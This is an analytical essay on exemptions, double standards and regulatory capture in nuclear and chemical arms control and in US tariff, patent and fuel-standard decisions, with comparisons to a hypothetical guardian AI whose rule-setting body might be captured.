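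Goldschmidt wants to reduce this discretion by treating any special report on a single state as a report of non-compliance unless it contains an explicit statement to the contrary. He thinks officials would be unlikely to hide serious breaches in the annual review to avoid that label, though some governments might object that they would. His reason is that the agency would lose its credibility if a concealed breach later turned out to be part of a weapons programme. Findlay disagrees, arguing that nobody can make the process "machine-like and automatic", because every case is different and any definition will fail in the marginal ones.

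A guardian AI would be much closer to Goldschmidt's scheme. If its rules required it to record every undeclared experiment as a violation, it would have recorded both South Korea's and Iran's. To keep some leniency, the listing body would have to write it into the rules, for example as a lighter penalty for states that disclose violations before inspectors find anything. South Korea might have qualified for its laser work but not for its plutonium work, which the agency had already detected. Its diplomats would have had good reason to lobby over how the rule defined early disclosure.

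### Iran from 2015 to 2025

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In May 2025 the IAEA released a report on undeclared nuclear material and related activities, which the Board had asked for the previous November, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) by the Institute for Science and International Security. On 12 June the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of its nuclear sites. Rafael Grossi, who now led the agency, said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

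Britain, France and Germany then used a clause in the 2015 arrangements that allowed any participant to bring back the UN sanctions. The sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the relief in place. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a veto, which normally protects a state from Council action, could instead restore the sanctions. They returned in late September 2025, although Iran, Russia and China called the step unlawful. Iran restricted inspections after the attacks, and at the end of the year the agency still could not verify what had happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

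Iran did breach its commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel, which has never joined the treaty, had made no such commitments. But Iran's nuclear sites were bombed by Israel and the United States, which is one of the five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. Neither country used a definition, threshold or exemption to decide whether to attack. They acted outside the inspection system, which a guardian AI would presumably prevent.

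### An exemption for India by name

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition. It had never joined the treaty, so it didn't break it, but it had promised Canada and the United States to use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. In 1992 the group adopted a rule that barred most nuclear trade with any state outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states unless that state opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection. This barred most nuclear trade with India, which would not open its weapons facilities.

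In September 2008 the group waived this rule for India alone. Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that its members adopted an American draft by consensus. The waiver, Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008), sets aside the requirement for full inspections when exports go to Indian civilian facilities that the IAEA inspects. It refers to India's commitments to separate civilian facilities from military ones, accept wider inspections of the civilian ones, control its exports and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests.

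Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes how the United States got the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree to an exemption for India. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested another weapon. India demanded a "clean" exemption. After three days of American pressure, including phone calls from the secretary of state, the objectors accepted slight changes and a statement from India's foreign minister. The exemption provides only for consultations if a member thinks they are necessary. Because the group acts by consensus, the United States needed every member's consent to create the exemption, but any one member could then prevent the group from ending the trade.

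The administration argued that the deal would bring India into the "nonproliferation mainstream" (White House (2006)). Bush's *Fact Sheet* on the plan also gave reasons for not offering the same deal to Pakistan and Israel, the two other nuclear-armed or presumably nuclear-armed states that had never joined the treaty. Pakistan had a worse record on proliferation and smaller energy needs. Israel had not declared itself a nuclear power and had no comparable need for energy.

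Pakistan's worse record is a strong innocent explanation for excluding it, since the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had run a smuggling network that supplied Libya's weapons programme, among others. A difference in records is a weaker explanation for excluding Israel, and it does not explain why the exemption had to name a country instead of setting general criteria. In March 2007 Israel proposed a dozen such criteria for trade with states outside the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel’s Nuclear Trade Proposal in the Context of the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal*, these criteria exposed shortcomings in India's case. An Israeli source later called the American approach "myopic", arguing that general criteria would have encouraged Israel and Pakistan to improve their conduct to qualify (Arms Control Association's *Israel States Strong Interest in Nuclear Energy*).

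Israel presumably proposed criteria that it expected to meet, but general criteria would still have given outsiders something to check. If India qualified because of its record, another state with an equal record could have demanded equal treatment. A guardian's listing body would face the same choice whenever it licensed its builders' project. It could name the project, which would leave a rival with nothing to appeal to, or publish the grounds for the licence so that a rival could apply on them too.

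### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

Some exemptions are formally open to everyone but useful to very few. South Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, like other standard agreements, covers nuclear material in "peaceful nuclear activities". The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from making nuclear explosives but does not forbid other military uses, such as submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement sets out how a state can withdraw material from normal inspections for such a use.

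The state must tell the agency what the activity is and confirm that it will not use the material for weapons while normal safeguards are suspended. The two sides then agree what the state will report and, as far as they can, how long the suspension will last. The agency must know the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. But its consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to see classified information about it. Normal safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

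No state had used the provision when Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS partnership in 2021. Australia plans to buy American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s and to build others with Britain. Their reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, probably hundreds of kilograms each. South Korea violated its agreement by failing to report a fifth of a gram of enriched uranium, yet Australia could lawfully keep enough for many bombs outside normal inspections. Australia asked the IAEA in 2023 to start negotiating an arrangement.

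The control point is an exemption based on purpose. Its text dates from the early 1970s, when several countries without nuclear weapons were interested in nuclear-powered ships, so nobody wrote it for Australia. Australia and the agency's staff are still negotiating the exemption's practical terms. China argues that the transfer would breach the treaty and that all the agency's members should settle the question together. Grossi has said he will bring any arrangement to the Board.

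Australia has a good case for favourable terms. It has a clean safeguards record, it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the submarines, and it will receive sealed reactors, from which removing the fuel would be difficult and conspicuous. A double standard would become visible only when other states applied. Brazil, which is building its own nuclear-powered submarine, opened talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2022. Iran told the agency in 2018 that it might build naval reactors. In October 2025 President Trump said South Korea could have a nuclear-powered submarine too. If the agency demanded more from any of these countries than from Australia, it would have to show that differences in enrichment plants, reactor design or past conduct justified the extra demands.

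### American limits on chemical inspections

A state can also write itself an exemption in its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives OPCW inspectors access to declared chemical plants and lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site elsewhere. The convention allows no reservations to its main articles, but the implementing law that the US Congress passed in 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security interests and bars inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory outside the country. The law also narrowed the range of chemical mixtures that companies had to declare, in effect setting a threshold for declaration.

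Congress controlled all three provisions, and the president controls the use of the veto. None of the three appears in the convention itself, so someone who read only that text would not know they existed. A guardian's threat definition could be just as fair on paper while a national law kept its sensors out of certain laboratories.

American companies feared that inspectors would take trade secrets, and officials had similar fears about defence sites. These worries were reasonable, and the convention partly addresses them by letting a host restrict what inspectors see during a challenge inspection, though the host cannot refuse the inspection. The veto has had little direct effect, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The ban on exporting samples may matter more in a dispute, since other governments would have to trust an analysis done inside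 the suspected state.

### The removal of José Bustani

The Brazilian diplomat José Bustani became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. Members reappointed him unanimously in 2000, before his first term ended. By early 2002 the American government wanted him removed, accusing him of financial mismanagement, a confrontational style and seeking inappropriate roles for the organisation. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have brought chemical weapons inspectors into the country while the United States was considering war.

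An American motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the OPCW's Executive Council in March. The United States then called a special session of all members, and in April they dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 it set aside the dismissal and awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 in moral damages. It held that members could not end an appointment whenever they chose, because a fixed term protects the head of an international organisation from political pressure. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and a successor was already in post.

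The tribunal's ruling shows that the members broke the rule meant to protect his independence, and the remedy came 15 months too late to restore it. The ruling does not prove that the United States acted because of Iraq, since the organisation did have money problems in 2002 and a manager can lose his employers' confidence for legitimate reasons.

The member states removed Bustani by using their control over who directs the inspectors, without changing any definition, threshold or exemption. A guardian could replace the inspectors and their director, and no government could dismiss it for being inconvenient, but the members of its listing body would still be people who could lose their jobs. If a government could remove the one member who opposed an exemption, it could wait for the replacement to arrive before trying to change the rules.

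## Tests of whether double standards weaken a regime

Critics of unequal enforcement often predict that states will become less willing to obey a regime's rules, accept its inspections or remain members if they see it favouring others. If they are right, double standards weaken the regime, which gives the people who write a threat definition a practical reason to keep it fair. Researchers have tested this prediction mainly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets five states keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to all other members.

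The tests have to separate legitimacy, the belief that a regime deserves obedience, from compliance, which is actual behaviour. A government may obey a rule it thinks is unfair out of fear, or secretly break one it thinks is fair. Argentina denounced the NPT as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, and stayed outside it for more than two decades. It joined in 1995, although the five nuclear powers still had their weapons, so the treaty's inequality can't by itself explain the change. By then Argentina had returned to civilian rule and ended its nuclear rivalry with Brazil.

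Bandarra (2026), in *Lessons for nuclear proliferation from the myth of Orpheus*, warns that states may keep praising the treaty while trusting it less. If so, near-universal membership is weak evidence that members think the treaty is fair.

### Disarmament and the spread of nuclear weapons

Many governments say the five nuclear powers have not kept their promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The most studied version of the prediction is that such a failure encourages other states to seek nuclear weapons. The political scientist Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, reviewed the arguments on both sides but did not run a statistical test. He listed the ways the nuclear powers' conduct might affect other states (through security calculations, bargaining within the regime, norms, domestic politics and the psychology of leaders) and asked how far each argument applied.

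Some of these links are direct, as when one state's arsenal drives a rival to build its own. Others are indirect, as when a resentful government that doesn't want a bomb refuses to help enforce the rules, which makes it easier for someone else to get one. In Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a summary of the review, Knopf considers fairness the strongest reason to expect a link. Psychological research shows that people react strongly to unequal treatment, so some governments may withhold cooperation even when the spread of weapons would harm them. He concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament would help, but the effect is "likely to be modest".

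He argues partly that the arguments against a link fail in some cases, so a link probably exists there. For example, people who think regional rivalry drives proliferation must allow for India, whose leaders often cite China's nuclear weapons. This makes some link plausible, but it doesn't show how large or common it is. The Indian example also concerns fear of a nuclear-armed neighbour more than resentment of an unfair rule.

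Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, looked for the link in data on the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011. He argues that security, economic and political factors explain other states' decisions, and that American nuclear policy explains little or nothing more. This is a serious problem for the view that cutting warheads slows proliferation. It is less of a problem for Knopf, who had already argued that non-nuclear states judge the nuclear powers by evidence of intent, such as ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests, rather than by their number of warheads. A state could see the United States cut thousands of warheads and still conclude that it meant to keep the rest forever.

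### Whether the treaty restrains its members

Another test is whether members of this unequal treaty behave differently from non-members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies of this question done by 2016. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

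The main difficulty is that states choose whether to join. A government that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up nothing by promising not to build them. If most members were like this, members would have a far better record than non-members even with a treaty that had no effect. Governments that did want weapons have a reason to hide it, so researchers cannot simply sort members by their original intentions.

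Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

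The matching can account only for measured differences. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but secret ambitions could be one that large. Historians also disagree about when some weapons programmes began and ended, and there are so few programmes that reclassifying a handful can change the findings. The estimate is reasonable evidence that the treaty restrains its members, but weaker evidence of how much.

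The comparison is an even weaker test of double standards, because every member joined a treaty that exempted the same five states. It shows that an unequal regime can restrain its members, but not whether an equal one would have restrained them more.

### Charges of hypocrisy

Unequal treatment might also weaken a regime by making the enforcers' own citizens less supportive of enforcement. The political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested this in survey experiments with Americans, published in 2024. Respondents read about American criticism of another country, and some also read a reply accusing the United States of a misdeed of its own. Such replies reduced support for the American position, especially when the misdeed was recent and resembled the one the United States was criticising.

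Experiments like this can establish cause better than the treaty studies because participants are randomly assigned to read the accusation or not. But they measure opinions minutes after participants read a short text. Governments decide on sanctions over months, under pressure from allies and companies, and may ignore a small fall in public support. The experiments also measure public opinion in an enforcing state, whereas the original prediction is about the states subject to enforcement.

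### Inspections after the India waiver

If resentment affects behaviour, it should show most clearly where cooperation is voluntary. Non-nuclear members of the NPT must accept some inspections, but they can choose whether to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors "expanded rights of access and information" (Fiker Institute, 2025). In September 2008, a waiver opened nuclear trade with India, giving a state outside the treaty a benefit that members had earned by giving up weapons. Some of those members might have responded by refusing to adopt the Protocol.

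Few states visibly did so. About 90 had an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2008, and about 140 did by the mid-2020s. Adoption continued at a similar pace for several years after the waiver and slowed later, when fewer states remained outside. These totals rule out a mass refusal, but not refusals by a few important states. Brazil announced in its national defence strategy of December 2008 that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Egypt has also declined the protocol, and objects that Israel remains outside the NPT.

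Brazil and Egypt both gave unfairness as their reason for refusing, although neither blamed the India waiver in particular. They may have wanted to refuse anyway and cited double standards because it was a respectable reason. Brazil wanted to protect the design of its centrifuges and was planning a nuclear-powered submarine, and Egypt had an embarrassing inspection record.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

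In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons and exempts no state. It came into force in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined, none of them nuclear-armed. African governments are among the ban's supporters, and The Loop, a political science site, describes their growing frustration at slow disarmament and at their exclusion from global forums.

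The ban is good evidence that many governments consider the older arrangement illegitimate, but it gives little reason to expect them to stop complying with it. None of them left the NPT to join the ban, and the new treaty requires them to keep at least the inspections they already accept. They protested the double standard by taking on further obligations, which suggests that they object to the exemption but still value the rule.

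### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, withdrew his last draft because of a dispute over one paragraph, which stated that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under international inspection.

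The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises closing speeches in which delegates made several incompatible accusations of unfairness. The American delegate called Iran "a prolific Treaty violator" that had held the other members hostage. Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked his country, and that the Western nuclear powers were themselves violating the treaty by keeping their arsenals. Russia's delegate complained that many delegations had come only to settle political scores. The European Union's representative blamed Russia's war in Ukraine and criticised China's "opaque nuclear build-up".

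The nuclear powers were able to cooperate on one subject. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the drafts, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle them to keep their weapons indefinitely. That principle would have addressed the exemption's missing end date, and the exempt states had enough influence over the text to remove it.

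Afterwards Ireland, speaking for a group that also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained that the nuclear powers had been less flexible than everyone else. But these governments did not cause the failure. Many non-nuclear states were ready to accept a weak text because they preferred it to none. The 2015 conference fits the prediction about double standards better. It collapsed when the United States blocked a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, a plan that Arab states wanted largely because of Israel's arsenal.

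Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that it was "simply wrong" to assume that others would keep their promises regardless. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) describes strong verbal support but weak follow-through. Both may be right about the danger, but the conference's failure didn't change anyone's legal obligations, and no member left because of it.

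### North Korea and Iran

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in 1993, suspended that notice, declared its withdrawal in January 2003, and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. It complained of double standards, accusing the inspectors of serving American interests. But it also said that the United States threatened it, and it had been concealing nuclear work that it could not easily have continued under inspection. Because all three are plausible motives, this single case cannot show that unfairness drives states out.

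Iran could become the next case. The United States and Israel began another round of attacks on 28 February 2026. The fighting later subsided, but the conflict remained unsettled. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reports that by November members of Iran's parliament had registered several bills to leave the NPT, and that the head of its national security committee was waiting for the leadership to decide. Another senior official had tied withdrawal to a renewal of the war.

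That condition suggests that the motive is security, but fear and resentment are hard to separate here. Two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, bombed sites that Iran had opened to inspectors. An Iranian official could see the bombing both as unequal treatment and as proof that membership offers no protection. If Iran leaves the treaty, supporters of either theory will be able to cite its departure as evidence.

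### Why states might tolerate inequality

Horovitz and Schneider (2026), in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, think critics pay too much attention to the treaty's conferences. They argue that a state gives up nuclear weapons because it expects its neighbours to do the same, so that nobody suffers a serious disadvantage. The promises about disarmament and civilian nuclear energy matter more in diplomacy than in defence policy. They therefore conclude that inequality makes the debates bitter but does not threaten the treaty. In their view, the greater risks would be a more aggressive Russia and China and an America less willing to lead.

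This theory fits much of the record. Of the more than 20 states that have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1970, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today. The theory also explains why Brazil and Egypt complain about the regime but stay in it. In a survey of foreign policy elites from 16 European members of NATO, signals that the United States might withdraw its troops increased support for acquiring nuclear weapons, as a security theory would predict.

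The theory is hard to disprove, however, because almost any decision to stay can be called a security decision. It also explains less of the indirect damage that worries Knopf. A state can keep its own promise for security reasons and still refuse to vote for sanctions on another state. US policy may provide a sharper test. Chevreuil (2026) found that American experts were increasingly discussing whether to tolerate nuclear weapons in friendly countries, though most remained opposed. An exemption for allies would create a new double standard and also give their neighbours a new reason for fear.

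On current evidence, double standards clearly damage belief in a regime and probably reduce voluntary cooperation by some states. There is little sign that they cause many states to break the regime's central rule or leave it.

### Subjects that cannot leave or resist

All these tests depend on choices that a guardian AI would take away. A state could not withdraw from its jurisdiction, refuse its sensors or build a forbidden technology in protest. Compliance would be almost complete whether people thought the threat definition was fair or believed its drafters had written it to favor their friends.

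If a guardian could compel compliance, the compliance rate would not show whether the rules were fair. Suppose that 5 of 100 states refuse a voluntary inspection when the rules are fair, and 20 refuse when the rules favour the listing body's allies. An observer who counts 20 refusals has good reason to investigate. If a guardian makes the same inspection compulsory, the observer counts no refusals in either case. A designer who judged the system by its compliance rate would give a captured guardian a perfect score.

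The signal that would disappear is noisy. North Korea complained of bias while hiding nuclear work, and both violators and states with clean records made the accusations at the 2026 conference. Discontent has also not forced the five nuclear powers to give up their exemption in more than half a century. Still, by refusing, Brazil showed the other members what it objected to and denied them something they wanted. People living under a guardian could still protest unless its rules forbade it, but the listing body would lose nothing by ignoring them. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that complaints within an organisation carry more weight when members can threaten to leave.

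If Horovitz and Schneider are right about motives, governments might accept an unequal guardian even while they could still prevent its launch. It would give them, with far more certainty, what they value in the NPT, which is the assurance that their rivals are not building the weapon. They would probably tolerate a few exemptions for its builders, as they have tolerated the five nuclear powers. Their calculation would change if the listing body later exempted a neighbour's weapons programme and stopped their own defences against it. Under the NPT, a state in that position can withdraw on three months' notice.

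## Statistical studies of who receives exemptions

Even if a guardian AI compelled everyone to comply, people could judge its fairness by looking at who received exemptions. Researchers have studied human agencies this way, comparing thousands of decisions to see whether political donors or officials' future employers do better than other applicants. Theories of capture predict that they do, but a gap in approval rates is not enough to confirm capture.

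### Merit and influence

Suppose an agency approves 25 per cent of strong requests and 5 per cent of weak ones, whoever files them. Suppose also that three quarters of the requests from politically connected firms are strong, compared with a quarter of those from other firms. The agency will then approve 20 per cent of the connected firms' requests and 10 per cent of the others', although it favours nobody. This could easily happen, because a firm that can afford lobbyists can also afford lawyers who know how to write a good request.

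To detect influence, researchers have to either compare requests of equal merit, though they can rarely measure merit directly, or look for a pattern that merit would not produce.

### Exclusions from the tariffs on China

In July 2018 the United States began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and within 14 months they covered almost all of the roughly $550 billion a year that it imported from China. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exclude a product from the tariffs. The office was more likely to agree if the tariff would do significant harm to American interests, if nobody outside China made a substitute, or if the product was not strategically important to China. It decided every request without a vote in Congress.

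Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, collected 52,747 requests and had complete data for 7,015, all from publicly traded companies or their subsidiaries. The office approved 14.6 per cent of these 7,015. For each company, they totalled its lobbying spending in the 2016 election cycle and the amount given to each party by its political action committee, which channels employees' donations to candidates. They then estimated how the chance of approval varied with this spending, relative to the company's assets.

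Republicans controlled the office, and companies that donated more to Republicans were more likely to win approval. When donations to Republicans were one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely companies differ), the chance of approval was 3.94 percentage points higher. For donations to Democrats, the same increase was associated with a chance 3.40 points lower, and for lobbying, 2.15 points higher.

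By these estimates, the office would approve about 146 of 1,000 typical requests. If the companies had all given one standard deviation more to Republicans, it would approve about 185, or 39 more. If they had instead given one standard deviation more to Democrats, it would approve about 112, or 34 fewer. One standard deviation of Republican donations is only about $44,000 for a company with $7.3 billion in assets, which was typical of the sample.

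The overall distortion was smaller, because most companies gave little or nothing and the effects of donations to the two parties partly cancelled out. Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending accounted for a net 94 of the 1,022 approvals in their sample, or about 13 for every 1,000 requests. This figure understates how many decisions changed, since it subtracts the requests that failed because of donations to Democrats from those that succeeded because of other spending.

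They also estimate that an approval added about $51 million to the value of the median company, based on share price movements over five days. The estimate depends heavily on the number of days measured. Over three days, the average gain was 0.02 per cent instead of 0.51 per cent, which would make an approval worth about $2 million.

### Whether donors filed better requests

The best evidence against the idea that politically active companies simply wrote better requests is that donations to Republicans and Democrats had opposite effects. If better requests were the reason, companies that gave to Democrats should also have done well.

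Donors to the two parties might still differ in other ways, such as what they import or where they are based. Fotak and colleagues used donations made at least two years before the tariffs, so companies could not have given the money to win exclusions. They compared companies within the same industry and type of product, controlled for the number of jobs at stake, and repeated the analysis without the most Republican states. The effects of donations persisted. The effect of lobbying was no longer statistically significant when they compared companies within the same state, so the evidence for it is weaker.

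The online appendix to *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2024) contains a closer comparison, limited to 1,836 requests in which different companies applied under the same product code and got different decisions. Donations to Democrats still clearly reduced the chance of approval, but the effect of donations to Republicans was significant only at the 10 per cent level, the loosest standard researchers normally use. Even this comparison does not fully control for merit, because one code can cover several products and the office may have had good reason to treat them differently.

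The study's measure of strategic importance is also doubtful. Fotak and colleagues estimate that being listed in "Made in China 2025", a Chinese industrial plan, cut a product's chance of exclusion by 67 percentage points, explaining that the office "virtually never" approved such requests. Yet in their own summary figures, these products make up 62 per cent of approved requests and 35 per cent of rejected ones, which implies an approval rate of about 23 per cent for products in the plan and 9 per cent for the rest. The main finding, on the effects of donations, holds with or without this measure. But the inconsistency makes it harder to accept their conclusion that one of the official criteria mattered more than politics.

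All the data come from one administration, so it is unclear from them whether others would behave the same way. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers wrote that they were only then obtaining data on the relatively few exclusions decided under President Biden. An exclusion also applied to every importer of the product, so a favour to a donor could help its competitors too. An exemption that covered only the applicant would be a more precise reward.

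### Steel and aluminium

The same researchers looked for political effects in another set of tariff exemptions and found none. The Commerce Department handled requests to import steel and aluminium free of the tariffs imposed in March 2018. It published the requests and let other companies object, and an inspector general monitored its work. Among 14,671 requests, of which the department approved 89 per cent, neither donations nor lobbying had a statistically significant effect. Objections from other companies and the lack of an American supplier had large effects.

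Fotak and colleagues conclude that openness and oversight kept politics out. This is plausible, but their test was too weak to establish it. The estimated effects of donations to each party went in the same directions as in the China study and were slightly larger per dollar given, relative to assets, but they were far too uncertain to be statistically significant. Companies in the steel and aluminium sample had given Republicans an average of 14 cents per million dollars of assets, compared with $2 in the China sample, so donations varied little. An agency that approves nearly nine requests in ten also has less room to favour donors.

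The evidence for the effect of objections is stronger. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra found in *Protection for Free?* (2013) that between 1999 and 2006, opposition from competing American firms also made Congress less likely to suspend a tariff. But an objection can contain useful information, such as that an American factory already makes the product, or it can be an attempt to keep a rival's costs high. A listing body that gave weight to objections would have to distinguish between the two.

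### Patent examiners and their future employers

Donations are a crude measure of influence because they go to politicians, not to the officials who decide. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied the officials themselves. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later take better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications for inventors. Like an exemption from a rule, a patent is valuable and depends on one official's judgement, although it is a right to exclude others. Supervisors must review junior examiners' decisions but mostly just approve them.

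Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about 1.02 million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and those examiners to the firms that later hired them. Examiners granted 63 per cent of the applications overall, but were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant one from a future employer. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which compares each examiner's treatment of the future employer with their treatment of other firms and adjusts for how successful each firm was in general.

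The office assigns applications within each technical unit roughly at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. But another innocent explanation is that an examiner who happened to see excellent work from a firm might grant it many patents and then want to work there.

Several of the results are hard to reconcile with that explanation:

- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from other patents. If the examiners had been rewarding excellent work, these patents should have been at least as good as the rest.
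- Examiners who later left were also generous to other firms near the one that hired them. For firms in the same postcode, the effect was about 5 percentage points in the strictest comparison.
- The extra leniency averaged 16 points in years when private employment was growing strongly and 7.4 points when it was weak. An examiner has more reason to please firms that are hiring.
- Departing examiners granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the office did not.

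Each test has weaknesses. For example, citations measure quality imperfectly, and a strong economy may change what firms file. Together, the four tests make a better case for influence than the tariff study, because an explanation based on merit would have to account for all four results.

Examiners also granted broader patents to firms that later hired them. Applicants normally have to narrow their claims during examination by adding qualifying words, about 65 on average to the shortest independent claim. Examiners required 11.5 to 13.9 fewer added words from their future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann note in an appendix that some of these estimates shrink when they limit the effect of extreme values. Counting only approvals would not reveal this kind of favour. A guardian's listing body could likewise license every applicant and still give its associates looser conditions.

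The main weakness is that the motives of the examiners and firms are unknown. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results do not imply explicit deals, since an examiner may just avoid annoying a firm that might soon offer a job. The total effect on the patent system was probably small, because only 7 per cent of applications went to examiners who later left for such firms, and only some of those applications came from the firm that hired the examiner.

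### Officials who are not lenient

The prospect of a future job does not always make officials lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite earlier studies of American bank examiners that tended not to find capture. They also cite a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The study found that law firms defending companies against the SEC hired the harsher SEC lawyers. An official who wants such a job may do better by showing skill than by doing favours.

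Some of the difference may come from the methods, since the bank studies compared states or periods and could miss a favour from one examiner to one firm. The jobs also differ. An SEC lawyer can impress a defence firm by winning cases against its clients, whereas a patent examiner who keeps rejecting a firm's applications mainly costs it money. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the effects vary from one agency to another. A member of a guardian's listing body who hoped to work for a laboratory that mostly wanted licences would be closer to the patent examiner's position.

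### Small oil refineries

The exemptions that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives small oil refineries show how hard it is to look for influence when nobody agrees on who deserves an exemption. American law requires refiners to blend renewable fuel into petrol and diesel or buy credits from those who do. A refinery that processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day can ask for an exemption if the rule causes it "disproportionate economic hardship", which the law does not define. The size limit applies to the refinery, not its owner, so many eligible refineries belong to large multinational companies.

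The EPA must consult the Department of Energy, which for years scored each request and recommended a full exemption, a partial one or none. GAO's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022) compares this advice with what the EPA did:

| Year the exemption was for | Department of Energy's advice | EPA's original decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4 full, 8 partial, 1 none | 7 granted, 6 denied |
| 2018 | 10 full, 21 partial, 5 none | 31 granted, 5 denied |
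| 2019 | 27 full, 4 partial, 1 none | 0 granted, 32 denied |

For 2018 the EPA gave a full exemption to every refinery for which the department had recommended at least a partial one. For 2019 the department's advice was more favourable, but the EPA denied every request. In 2022 it also reversed the 31 exemptions for 2018, although it did not make those refineries comply retroactively in the usual way.

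Some of these changes have public explanations. In 2015 Congress told the Department of Energy to be less strict. By 2022 the EPA had concluded that no refinery suffered hardship from the rule, because refineries recover the cost of credits through the price of their fuel. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the 2022 denials. Under a new approach, the EPA decided 175 requests in August 2025, granting 63 in full, granting 77 in part and denying 28 (EPA, 2025). EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) granted 18 of 34 requests in full and 11 in part.

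BIC Magazine reports that the EPA has faced pressure from both oil refiners and farmers. The EPA's decisions swung sharply from year to year, but GAO's auditors did not test whether politically connected refineries did better than others. They found that neither agency had written procedures for these decisions, which could produce the same swings without outside influence. Representatives of 11 refineries told the auditors they could not work out why their requests had received the scores they did.

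A test for influence would need a measure of which refineries deserved an exemption, and the evidence on that conflicts. GAO found that in trades between companies of very different sizes, the smaller one got a price for credits that was 2.4 per cent worse on average, but it could not determine whether this made a real difference to any refinery. *Industry Compliance Costs Under the Renewable Fuel Standard* found that when credits became more expensive, the share prices of large refiners fell but those of small and medium ones did not change. If small refineries are no worse off under the rule, every exemption is a favour, and comparing one refinery with another would not reveal that.

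Outsiders also cannot check the EPA's reasoning in individual cases. The EPA puts the details about each refinery in confidential appendices because the companies say those details include business secrets.

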